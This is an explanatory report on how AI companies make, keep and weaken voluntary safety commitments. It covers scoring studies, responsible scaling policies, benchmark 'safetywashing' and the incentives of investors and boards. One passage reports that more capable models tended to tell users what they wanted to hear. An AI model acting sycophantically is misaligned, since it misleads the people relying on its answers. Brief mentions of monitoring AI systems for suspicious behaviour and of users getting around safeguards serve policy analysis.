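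1. Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable.
3. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold.
4. Do not develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold.
5. Publish a safety framework containing the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

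The fourth step could cost a company a product worth billions, although each company sets its own thresholds.

The newest promises are in the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups signed it, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta. Signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The compliance promise requires little of a company where no authority has set or recognised a standard.

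CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The official versions also differ slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among its urgent priorities, while the Canadian version omits the word. The Paris Call is too new for anyone to have checked compliance.

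### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, carried out the most thorough check of the 2023 promises. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the promises' own wording, then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024 for evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

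The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities, partly with outside experts | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
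| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

The highest score in the table overstates how well companies did, because those that make no audio or images passed automatically. The eight companies that make audio or images averaged about 84%. The testing results are more worrying, because Wang and colleagues found public evidence of testing by outside experts at only half the companies.

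The lowest score was for protecting weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The three indicators are whether a company stores its weights securely, has a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits access to staff who need it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two indicators each, and Amazon and Google met one each. That is eight out of a possible 48 across the 16 companies, or 17%, the figure in the paper's summary.

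However, the paper is inconsistent about Palantir, a data analysis company. Its text lists Palantir among the companies with none of the three indicators, but its detailed tables show Palantir with all three, which would raise the total to 11 cells, or 23%. The difference changes the overall average by less than one percentage point, and on either count at least ten of the 16 companies had no public evidence that they protected their weights.

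A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough evidence in what the company had published, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well but say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

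The scores can also be too generous, because the evidence comes from the companies. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with those steps.

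Several companies have published accounts of how they kept their promises, but Wang and colleagues rejected some of the claims. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public information. Salesforce cited its scheme for rewarding people who find security flaws but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its promises to what it has done, but did not accept every entry as proof.

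The study is therefore better evidence of what the public can verify than of what companies did. Its findings are still a serious criticism of the promises, because one of their stated aims was to earn public trust.

### Auditing the Seoul promises

Publishing a framework is the easiest Seoul promise to check, because a company that hasn't published one has broken the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that 12 of the 20 signatories published one. Six published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework that covers AI that runs on its devices.

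Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral signed the Paris Call five months later, so breaking its earlier promise evidently did not prevent it from making a new one.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories on whether they had done what they promised by the February 2025 deadline. No company got higher than a B−, and six got an F, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

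Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used a more detailed method, scoring 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Those older industries have had decades to develop their methods, so the low scores partly reflect how young AI risk management is. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

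The most important weakness is in the thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. This undermines the strongest Seoul promise, because outsiders cannot show that a company released a model above an intolerable level of risk if the company has not said what that level is.

Stelling and colleagues judged the documents, not the companies' conduct. It is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which proposes that outsiders review their compliance. At the time, only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commission such reviews.

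### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their overall safety practices, including some of their promises. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades.

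Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

These grades don't show which companies kept their promises. Z.ai ranks fifth despite breaking its promise to publish a framework, two places above xAI, which published one. Alibaba Cloud, which ranks sixth, never signed the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor safety is hard to distinguish from poor disclosure in the Index. For example, Anthropic told the Institute that it had put most of its framework into practice, but the Institute could not independently confirm this.

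The Institute campaigns on AI as well as grading companies. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the Institute's own 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and one of its seven experts runs Encode, which sponsored California's SB 53. The Index is also less independent of Stelling and colleagues' work than it appears, because its indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI, the nonprofit where they worked. The low marks that frameworks receive in both assessments therefore partly reflect a shared method.

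### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Wang and colleagues gave Google 86% for public reporting in their study, which covered the period up to the end of 2024. Three months after that period ended, Google faced the best-known accusation that a company had broken its promise.

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free, without publishing any information about safety tests. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, a protest group. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google still had not published a safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the White House and at an international summit. Google later published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests.

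In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI calling the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They also objected that the card was minimal, gave no substantive detail about outside evaluations, and left unclear whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. They wanted Google to set a timetable for future safety reports, TIME reported.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments. It said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the AI Security Institute and other outside testers. But it also said it had given the Institute Gemini 2.5 only after the March release.

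Google's reply does not address the complaint about timing. Its tests can support its claim to have assessed the risks, but people were using the model before they could read the results. Calling a release "experimental" makes little difference to the risk when anyone can use it. Google's best defence is that the promises were loosely worded. A company that promises to report publicly, without saying when, can be late without clearly breaking its word. The parliamentarians' request for a timetable was therefore more useful than their argument over whether Google had broken its promises.

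### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI made a public promise that sounded unusually precise. It said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the work of a new "superalignment" team, created to work out how to control AI much smarter than people.

In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the 20% it had promised. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do".

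That August, Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". The new wording could cover more computing power, but also a broader range of work. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and later had 1,000, the original promise would amount to 20 units, or 2% of the larger total, while 20% of everything would be 200 units. However, the original 20 units were for controlling superintelligence, while "safety efforts" could include teaching a chatbot to refuse rude requests.

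OpenAI gave no figures with either version of its promise that would let outsiders check it, so neither version is a costly signal. Some of the people who say OpenAI broke the original promise were in a position to know, which makes the accusation credible, but most of them spoke anonymously.

### When a safety score measures something else

Companies also cite benchmark scores as proof of safety. A score can be accurate and still mislead, if the benchmark mostly rewards models for being more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how common this is. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety. They proceeded in three steps:

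1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's score on it became its "capabilities score".
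3. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by safety and by capability, then calculated how well the two rankings matched.

For the last step, they used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%.

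| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
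| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first four benchmarks therefore track capability at least as closely as tests designed to measure it. A company could train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and announce progress on safety without doing any safety work.

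Ren and colleagues give a real example from a bias test called BBQ. One version of the test supplies the information needed to answer each question, so it mainly tests comprehension, and its correlation with capability is 77%. The test's creators included this version as a comparison for the one with ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind reported it as a measure of safety. This could be an honest mistake, and Ren and colleagues do not try to establish motives.

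More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so the problem would probably have grown if companies had relied on capability alone to fix it.

A property can matter even if it correlates highly with general capability. A medical chatbot that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer for patients, whether the improvement came from safety research or a bigger model. Ren and colleagues exclude such gains because they define safety research as work on goals that can be separated from general capability. That definition is useful for judging what a company has done beyond its normal commercial work, but less useful to a patient. The correlations also come from one group of models from 2024 or earlier, and may differ for today's models.

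Ren and colleagues recommended that creators of safety benchmarks report how closely scores track capability. The 2026 AI Safety Index uses four sets of benchmarks, including one from the Center for AI Safety, to grade current harms. But the Future of Life Institute now advises treating the results as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture", because they miss problems such as chatbot-linked self-harm and the concentration of power.

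### Did signing change what companies did?

None of these studies measures the effect of signing. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies to sign the White House promises scored 69% on average, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. They suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the promises. All 16 companies in the study had signed, so it has no unsigned companies for comparison, and it also lacks scores from before July 2023. They recommend that companies report what they changed because of a promise.

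The best evidence that a promise had an effect comes from the Seoul commitments. METR's analysis of safety frameworks in August 2024 covered three companies. By March 2025, just after the deadline, METR (2025) counted 12 companies with frameworks, all of them signatories. They had promised to publish a specific document by a set date, so anyone could see who had failed to do it. Without that promise, so many companies probably would not have published similar documents within a few months, although the European Union was also drafting rules that would require them.

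There is little evidence from companies that did not sign. Two of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, did not sign in Seoul, and neither has published a framework. Five of the seven that signed have. Signing may have led companies to publish, or companies may have signed because they already intended to publish. Publishing a framework also does not necessarily change a company's practices, as Stelling and colleagues' low scores suggest.

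A better study would score signatories and similar companies that did not sign, both before and after the promise. Suppose the signatories' average rose from 40% to 60%, while the others' rose from 35% to 50%. Since the others gained 15 points without signing, signing might explain only five of the signatories' 20 points. Even five could be too high if the signatories were already planning to improve faster, or too low if the promise also put pressure on the others.

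Such a study is harder now than in 2024 because SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require some of the practices that companies promised, so researchers could easily credit a promise with the effect of a law. Researchers could still study the Paris Call, because OpenAI and Anthropic were among its first signatories and Google and Meta, which face many of the same laws, were not. They would have to record what all four companies do now, before the promised common framework exists.

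## Why have companies weakened their own safety rules?

A company that no longer wants to follow a safety rule can rewrite it instead of breaking it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each loosened a published safety rule between February 2025 and February 2026, and all three pointed to what competitors were doing or might do. A company can fall behind if it is the only careful one, but all three already had competitors when they wrote the rules.

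### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Until February 2026, Anthropic's version worked like this:

1. **Thresholds.** Anthropic described abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon.
2. **Tests.** It tested new models for those abilities. From October 2024 it had to make a positive case that a model was still well short of each threshold, because a fixed list of tests might miss new risks.
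3. **Safeguards.** A model that reached a threshold needed a stricter set of protections, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level. Level 3 includes software that screens questions and answers for dangerous content, and better security against theft of the model.
4. **Consequences.** If the protections were not ready, Anthropic would hold the model back.

The other steps mattered because of the last one. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model only if it was far enough below the threshold or already had the stricter protections. Anthropic had also written, in a sentence PC Gamer quotes, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

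The tests were less decisive than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish. Anthropic applied the level 3 protections anyway in May 2025. It describes the cost as reasonable, which helps to explain why it followed the rule.

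### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's 2018 principles included general aims and a list of uses the company would not pursue. The list ruled out weapons, other technology meant mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms, according to Data Center Dynamics. Google deleted the list when it rewrote the principles on 4 February 2025. The company now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law, the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reports.

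An employee could have cited Google's old text to oppose a contract for a targeting system. Under the new text, the company could accept the contract and appoint someone to oversee the work.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the change by describing a "global competition" for AI leadership, according to Fortune (2025). They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security", Fortune reported. They also argued that the technology had evolved since 2018. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC accused Google of breaking its promise.

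Someone who thinks democracies need AI weapons could reasonably call Google's 2018 pledge a mistake. But that argument doesn't depend on anything Google had learned about AI since then, and Google could have made the same argument when it gave up its Pentagon contract.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In the 15 April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would do this only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, checked that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

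Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune. The Decoder notes that the change came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

The least careful company could set the standard for everyone. The fourth condition limits this danger if "more protective" means more protective than the rival. If two companies both followed the rule, neither could adopt weaker safeguards than the other. But one reckless developer that ignored the rule could still lead the rest to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level. The third condition is weaker than it looks, since a company can always argue that a second dangerous system adds little risk once the first is on the market.

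### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the biggest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the measures the company plans to take whatever others do from more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, but only in two situations:

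- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then contain the risk of catastrophe before going ahead, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then do at least as well as they do.

The most likely situation falls between these two, with several companies close together and at least one careless or secretive. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, although it later added that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

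Anthropic's main reason is that the total danger depends on every developer. It argued that if one careful company stopped, the developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet. It added that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. Anthropic cites a report from the think tank RAND, which describes RAND's own highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

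Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. It rejected this option as contrary to the policy's spirit, which counts in its favour.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders still thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. A board member contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reports. The image is awkward for Anthropic because Odysseus needed a rope he couldn't untie. He knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them.

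### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which the company treats as the start of serious recursive self-improvement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the threshold can be met if the company observes or expects two years of normal AI progress in one year, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If AI normally advances ninefold in a year, it would advance 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled pace.

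On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement of this. In a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the earlier document assessed a single model and the filing relied on a forecast.

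METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the line. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic, however, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the line by then.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its policy instead contained these plans:

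- run ambitious research projects on security;
- log all critical AI development, and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- test its models' alignment systematically;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish risk reports, with review by at least one outside expert group.

Anthropic judged that it had completed the fourth item for its safeguards against biological weapons on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter, and say a developer should be able to argue convincingly that not even a team backed by a powerful state or an insider with full access could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

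Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar threshold, and meeting it would have required the company to put safeguards in place or hold back. The company dropped that rule less than nine months before announcing that it had met the threshold. Because it had left the higher safety levels largely undefined, nobody can say exactly what the old rule would have required.

### Why a lone promise fails

Game theorists call the competition argument a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause until their safeguards are ready. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better for the company.

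| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 3 each | Company 0, rival 4 |
| **Company races** | Company 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

The company does better by racing, whether its rival pauses or races. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

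Now suppose one company promises to pause whatever its rival does. Even if it keeps the promise, the rival will race, knowing it can get 4 while the first company gets 0. The first company could get 1 by racing too, so it will break its promise unless the damage to its reputation would be greater than 1.

The argument depends heavily on assigning a result of 0 to a company that pauses alone. That company might win over customers, staff or regulators, or its rival might slow down once nobody is close behind. If these effects raised the lone pauser's result to 2, pausing would beat racing even against a rival that races.

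Anthropic has begun a partial test of whether a company can slow down and still prosper. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interpreted the company's first filing to mean that it would not slow down alone. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Pausing releases is less of a sacrifice than pausing training, because a company can keep using unreleased models in its own research. If Anthropic prospers, it will have shown only that a company can withstand a pause in releases.

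### When a conditional promise can hold

A company's promise to pause if its rival does changes the rival's choice. The rival gets 3 if it pauses but only 1 if it races, because the first company will then race too. Two companies that both make this promise have good reason to keep it, provided each can tell what the other is doing.

The companies do not need perfect information about each other. Suppose one company secretly races, and the other notices with probability *q* and races as well. The company that cheats gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 3*q*. Pausing honestly brings 3, so cheating is better than pausing only when *q* is below one third. In practice, the chance of detection would have to be higher than that, because a company might notice too late and because there are more than two developers. If each of five rivals is 90% likely to comply, independently of the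 others, the chance that all five comply is only 59%.

A law could have the same effect. If a company were certain to be fined more than 1 for racing, pausing would be its better choice whatever the rival did.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's current rules both depend on what rivals do, but they have opposite defaults. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it confirms that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has strong evidence that its rivals are safe or far behind. OpenAI's rule is therefore stricter when companies know little about each other.

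Better information would make Anthropic's promise stronger. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee them and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. Competition makes companies reluctant to allow checking, even though it is also the reason checking is necessary.

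### Did the companies see this coming?

Cutting corners on safety to win a race was a familiar problem long before 2023. The Asilomar principles warned against it in 2017, and research leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind endorsed them.

Anthropic also says it recognised from the start that some later safeguards "would likely be difficult or impossible" to achieve alone. It hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help. That hope was reasonable in September 2023, weeks before the Bletchley summit, but Anthropic did not make its promise conditional on government help. It says the old policy bound it "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

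Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause probably earned it more trust than a conditional one would have. According to Mowshowitz, many people relied on that promise when making important decisions. If Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause only if its rivals did, those people could have considered that. This criticism holds even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would achieve nothing.

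### Learning or retreat?

Companies that write rules for technology that doesn't exist yet will get some of them wrong, so some revision is healthy. In its October 2024 update, for example, Anthropic moved from assessing its models every three months to every six, because it had found that teams were testing often at the expense of testing thoroughly. This loosened the schedule without changing the company's aim.

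Competition is a different kind of reason, because a company can cite it against any burdensome rule. Anthropic did learn something about the danger from the ambiguous biology tests. But not knowing whether a model is dangerous is usually a reason for caution, as Anthropic treated it in May 2025, and a poor reason to stop promising a pause.

A change is also more suspicious if it comes just as a rule begins to apply. In the month when Anthropic activated its level 3 protections, it narrowed their security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. This explanation is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it a year earlier.

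If a company revises its safety rules honestly, some revisions should make them stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic also redefined its research threshold in April and July, then declared in November, based on a forecast, that it had met the threshold. A company trying to avoid the threshold would probably have waited for proof. But the declaration had milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the old policy, which would have required a pause if safeguards were missing.

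By these standards, Google's revision looks most like a retreat. OpenAI at least announced its exception before using it. Anthropic explained its change most fully, but it also dropped the most demanding promise of the three.

Requiring advance notice would make it easier to tell whether a company changed a safety rule because it had learned something or because it was backing away from a commitment. The company would have to announce the change before knowing exactly when the rule would become inconvenient. Anthropic's board approves changes to its safety policy in consultation with the Trust, and the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. California's SB 53 does not require advance notice either, and Anthropic uses separate documents to comply with it. If Anthropic had been required to give a year's public notice in February 2026, its promise to pause would still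 have been in force when the company met the threshold in November.

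## Do safety promises serve investors?

A safety promise can be both sincere and profitable. A restaurant owner who cleans the kitchen because she is afraid of poisoning someone will probably also win customers. Evidence that safety is profitable therefore doesn't show that a company is lying about it. A company's behavior when a promise stops being profitable is more revealing, as is whether anyone can stop the company from breaking it.

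Anthropic is the best case to study because it has built its public identity around safety and, in November 2026, sold shares to the public. It therefore had to tell investors what it thinks of its own technology, and it could face legal penalties if it misled them.

### How a reputation for safety could make money

Business customers might pay for safety. A bank, for example, wants a chatbot that follows instructions and keeps clients' data private, so it may prefer a careful supplier. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. This shows that Anthropic chose a good market, but it doesn't show that those customers were buying safety. When growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz blamed product issues: unpopular models, a strong competitor from OpenAI and the data-retention terms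 of one Anthropic model. There is no good public evidence that businesses pay extra to lower the risk of a catastrophe, and it would be odd for one to pay much for a benefit that everyone else would share.

The evidence is better for recruitment. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that most early employees came from the AI safety community. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so this gave the new company an advantage. The risk is that people who join for safety may leave over it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation drew attention in September, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The company now has over 5,000 employees, and nobody has published how many came because of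 its safety reputation.

A careful company should also have fewer accidents and therefore fewer lawsuits, and regulators might trust it more. Nobody has measured either effect. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety could instead bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list many possible risks in such filings, so the warning is not a forecast. But Anthropic had already had one serious fight with the government when it wrote it.

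Safety could also raise a company's value directly. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year, investors want an 8% return, and there is a 2% chance each year of a disaster that ends the business. The company is worth roughly 10 ÷ (0.08 + 0.02), or $100 billion. If investors come to believe the yearly chance is only 1%, the value rises to about 10 ÷ 0.09, or $111 billion.

No one has estimated this premium for a real AI company. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the company published its filing, with a possible range of 5.5 to 8.5 afterwards. Analysts evidently consider Anthropic's governance, but PitchBook's open questions were about who would control the company, not whether its models were safe. The share price is no better a measure. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and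 nine days later Nolan reported that it had fallen closer to $1 trillion. Its reputation for safety cannot have changed enough in nine days to explain that.

### The harm that shareholders do not pay for

Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, which limits how much they have reason to spend on safety. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost the public $10 trillion. The public's expected loss is $100 billion, but the shareholders' is at most $10 billion. A safeguard that removed the danger for $20 billion would therefore be a bad investment for the company, even though it would spare the public an expected loss five times as large.

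Real shareholders might care a little more than this, because the accident would also damage other companies they own and the world they live in. But these losses barely affect the price of one company's shares.

Insurance normally corrects part of the problem, because insurers charge reckless customers more. Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, investors have good reason to want AI that doesn't leak data or insult customers, but not enough reason to want AI that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

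### When venture capitalists made promises

Investors have also made safety promises. In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit that a leading venture capitalist helped found, published voluntary AI commitments for start-ups and the firms that fund them. More than 35 venture capital firms signed. The commitments call for start-ups to get their leaders' support for responsible AI, be open about how their systems work, forecast risks and benefits, test their products, and keep improving them. The investors promised only to make reasonable efforts to encourage these practices.

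Although an investor could keep the promise by sending a few emails, other investors and founders attacked it on social media. They saw it as an invitation to regulate start-ups, and some suggested that founders avoid taking money from the signatories. A month earlier, the investor Marc Andreessen, who later helped to fund Leading the Future, had published a manifesto that listed "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress.

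The argument suggests that investors disagreed about whether safety promises pay. A firm that signed might appeal to cautious customers and officials but lose founders who wanted to move fast. The backlash also gave firms somewhat more to lose by signing than the text of the commitments alone did, which made signing slightly better evidence of sincerity.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

If shareholders want too little safety, a company can try to give someone else the final say. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a business to raise money, but capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in charge. In its legal documents, OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, so it could in principle choose safety over profit.

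On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, who had helped set up the think tank CSET, was one of the four directors who made the decision. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at some $86 billion. Although the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, he was back within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

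The record does not clearly support the common description of this as a victory of investors over safety. A law firm that investigated for the new board blamed a breakdown in trust and found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. The crisis does show that a board's power is fragile when the staff and the supplier of computing power can both leave, and that investors can influence the outcome without a vote.

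In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed the restructuring that October. The restructuring turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove directors and about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%.

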